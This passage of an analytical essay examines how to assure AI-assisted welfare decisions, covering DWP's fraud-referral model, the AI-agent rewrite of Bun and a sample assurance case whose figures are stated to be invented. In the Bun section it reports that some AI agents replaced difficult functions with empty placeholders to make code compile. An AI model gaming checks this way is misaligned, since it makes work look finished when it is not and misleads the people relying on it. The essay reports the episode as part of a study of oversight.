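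A change in the mix of claimants can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software gets 1% of employees' claims wrong and 6% of self-employed people's claims. If 10% of claimants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 1.5%. If a recession raises their share to 40%, the rate doubles to 3%. The agency can re-weight old test results for the new mix, as it did with the pension fund's results and as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends. It can't do this for a group that was missing from the tests. Kaur makes the more general point that, without an assumption linking two populations, a clean result on one puts no upper limit on the harm in the other.

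Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern. They found 105 on agents' behaviour and only 14 on whether validation holds over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but an agency looking for a proven retesting schedule will have few studies to draw on.

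### Errors that experts cannot see

Suppose everyone at the agency and the contractor believes that regular gifts from a grandparent count as income. For two years the software drafts 150 refusals a month on this basis, and the specialists approve them. Then a court rules that such gifts don't count. All 3,600 refusals were wrong, even though every review record shows a competent specialist applying the rule as they understood it.

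None of the tests of human review would have found this error, because the people who wrote the seeded errors and the second reviewers held the same belief. Good records would help afterwards, because the agency could use the reason codes to find the 3,600 people. To find such errors sooner, the agency needs evidence from people who see the claims differently, such as appeal judges, welfare advisers and claimants. Since many people never appeal or complain, it should also call a random sample of those it refused, ask what happened, and have an outside lawyer look at the doubtful cases.

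A stronger AI model may also find what people miss. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the code containing its caching bug, along with the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, but the result is a good reason to recheck old decisions with a newer model.

Other harms are visible only across many cases. Suppose 400 people a month with foreign bank statements have borderline claims, where either outcome would be defensible. The software refuses 45% of them, but only 30% of comparable claims with domestic statements. That makes 60 extra refusals a month, but a specialist who checks one letter at a time would find nothing to correct.

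The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a disparity of this kind. It uses a model to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. A DWP employee then looks at the evidence and makes the decision, which DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) calls the "ultimate safeguard". DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests and doesn't tell the employee whether the model referred a request or how risky it rated it. These are sensible protections against automation bias.

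DWP's analysis of requests from April 2024 to March 2025 found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although employees rejected the referred requests of both groups at the same rate. The model also referred some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although its referrals of those groups were less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model but considered it reasonable to keep using it, with "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It pointed out that legitimate requests referred by the model were typically delayed by only one day.

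Employees could correct a wrong suspicion, but the person had still been put through the extra check. Employees also couldn't have seen the pattern across groups from their own cases. DWP needed totals for each group, which it lacked for many groups because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could analyse. Its test also counted a referral as correct if an employee refused to pay, so if the model and the employees were biased against the same people, the test could count that bias as accuracy.

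The IMA (2026), the UK body that monitors the rights of EU citizens who settled there before Brexit, has since looked at the model and said it was assured that DWP had effective safeguards against unnecessary bias. It relied partly on reports by other public bodies. This outside opinion is useful, but it can't supply the data that DWP doesn't hold.

### When there is too much to read

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

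The change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, without sleeping, Sumner would have had to read more than one line a second. Sumner did read a lot of the code next to the original, but relied mainly on other checks:

- Bun's existing tests, which run the program and compare the results with the expected ones. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old program and the new one.
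- The Rust compiler, which rejects some kinds of faulty code. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.
- At least two AI reviewers for each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong.

Sumner mostly supervised the process. When agents had to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions instead of repairing each function by hand. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

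The tests missed 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step ended up inside a check that Rust leaves out of released software, so the feature worked in test builds but failed for some users. The team later added software that feeds Bun unusual input around the clock, which has led to about 15 more fixes.

Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project and is openly hostile to Sumner, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the same tests had missed many bugs in the old version, so they can't justify a million lines of "unreviewed" code. "Unreviewed" ignores the code Sumner read and the AI reviews, but the objection is partly right. The tests could show that the new program behaved like the old one only in the cases they covered, and the 19 faults are evidence of gaps in that coverage. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust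 rewrite with AI?*, likewise says that repeating the rewrite requires an extremely robust set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well.

The benefits service has no check as good as Bun's tests. Software can check every letter's arithmetic, dates and income limits, but no existing program gives the right answer to every claim. The closest equivalent is the set of 2,000 reference claims, which is far smaller. A family may also lose its home before anyone corrects a wrong refusal, whereas programmers can fix a software fault and release a new version.

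Pressure to use AI at higher speed will come anyway. If the contractor sent 200,000 letters a month, the same eight specialists would have 17 seconds to review each one. At that volume, they would do more good by building tests, investigating complaints and studying random samples closely than by approving every letter. An outsider would then learn very little from their individual approvals, and the important records would be of the tests, the changes and what people did about the failures.

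### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each part. Suppose the contractor has fixed the problems of November 2026, when 60 letters went out unreviewed, and the agency has to decide whether the service may continue for six months, until 30 June 2027. The main claim is that the service is safe enough to do so with the current software, instructions and team, for the benefits it now handles. The agency has defined "safe enough" through the first four claims below, and the fifth claim is that the evidence still applies. The results below are invented.

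| Claim | Evidence | Doubts | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist approves every letter before it goes out | The records match the mailing house's list, and its system now rejects letters without an approval | An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the letter | One letter sent without approval |
| Fewer than 250 of 20,000 letters a month are wrong | An independent auditor decided 1,000 random claims again and found 5 wrong letters, which gives a range of 32 to 233 a month | The auditor may misread a rule in the same way as the specialists | 20 or more wrong letters in a later sample, or a court ruling that makes a common type of letter wrong |
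| The software treats fewer than 3 claims a year from people in danger as routine | It may not draft refusals for them, and it recognised all 300 test claims | Real claims may look different, and the list of dangers may be incomplete | Three missed claims in three months |
| No group gets worse decisions without good reason | Monthly figures for refusals and successful appeals by group | Data on disability and ethnicity are missing | A large gap that nobody can explain after two months |
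| The service is still the one that was tested | A log of changes, with new tests after each | The software company may change something without notice | A change on AIUC's list that nobody assessed |

Tests before release show whether a new version is worse, and the limit on refusals protects some people even if the version is faulty. Monitoring finds gaps between groups. The auditor's sample covers the errors that specialists introduce as well as those they miss, and doesn't depend on the contractor's opinion of its own work. People can use complaints and appeals to challenge every row, including the assumptions that the agency, the contractor and the auditor share.

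The third claim is the weakest, because it depends on the testers' imagination. The agency shouldn't wait for three missed claims before it acts. It could stop all routine refusals after the first one, until somebody finds the cause. The second claim still accepts up to 3,000 wrong letters a year, a number the agency should have to defend in public.

A named official should sign the conclusion. AIUC wants it to state the system assessed, the limits of the assessment, the evidence, important findings, remaining risks, conditions of approval and events that require reassessment. This makes it harder to reuse the conclusion for a different system or a later year.

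The contractor might refuse to let the auditor see some of the evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) has a separate grade for this, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The agency should adopt this grade, because otherwise a contractor can do better by hiding a bad result than by showing it. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a private firm's tool for tagging documents, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence, and nobody has yet shown that systems become safer after such an assessment.

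### One control among several, or indispensable?

For AI actions with serious consequences, AIUC lists advance human approval as one option alongside dual control, limits on rate or value, automated monitoring and escalation to a person. It would choose among them according to the risk. DWP, by contrast, places the human decision above its other safeguards.

Human review doesn't deserve priority over other ways to catch errors. In the seeded test, the specialists missed a quarter of the errors, including 70% of those in documents the draft didn't mention. A simple program that adds up every bank statement might prevent more wrong letters than a ninth specialist would. Calling review the ultimate safeguard can also make other safeguards seem less urgent. DWP's employees decided every referred request, but the statistics led to the decision to retrain the model.

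The case for a human decision is stronger when it rests on needs that a lower error rate doesn't meet. A claimant may have a reason that the rules don't cover, and a specialist with authority can listen and make an exception or ask for one. Some decisions depend on judgements that people are entitled to dispute with whoever makes them, such as whether two flatmates form one household. A person who loses the money for their rent can reasonably expect someone to have considered their case and to answer for the result.

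A person should make the decision when it requires judgement, could take away something essential and would be hard to reverse. Most routine renewals don't meet all three conditions. If 3,000 of the contractor's monthly drafts are refusals and the specialists spend all their time on those, they have 19 minutes for each instead of 2.88, so they can read the file and telephone the claimant.

This would leave 17,000 awards to automated checks and sampling by other people. Some of those awards would be too low, which can hurt a family as much as a refusal, so the agency would have to reserve some of the specialists' time for awards well below what the claimant asked for. It would also need a legal basis for decisions that no person considers. Without one, the contractor has to keep assigning a specialist to every letter, and the agency should then pay for enough specialists to make their review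 more than a formality.
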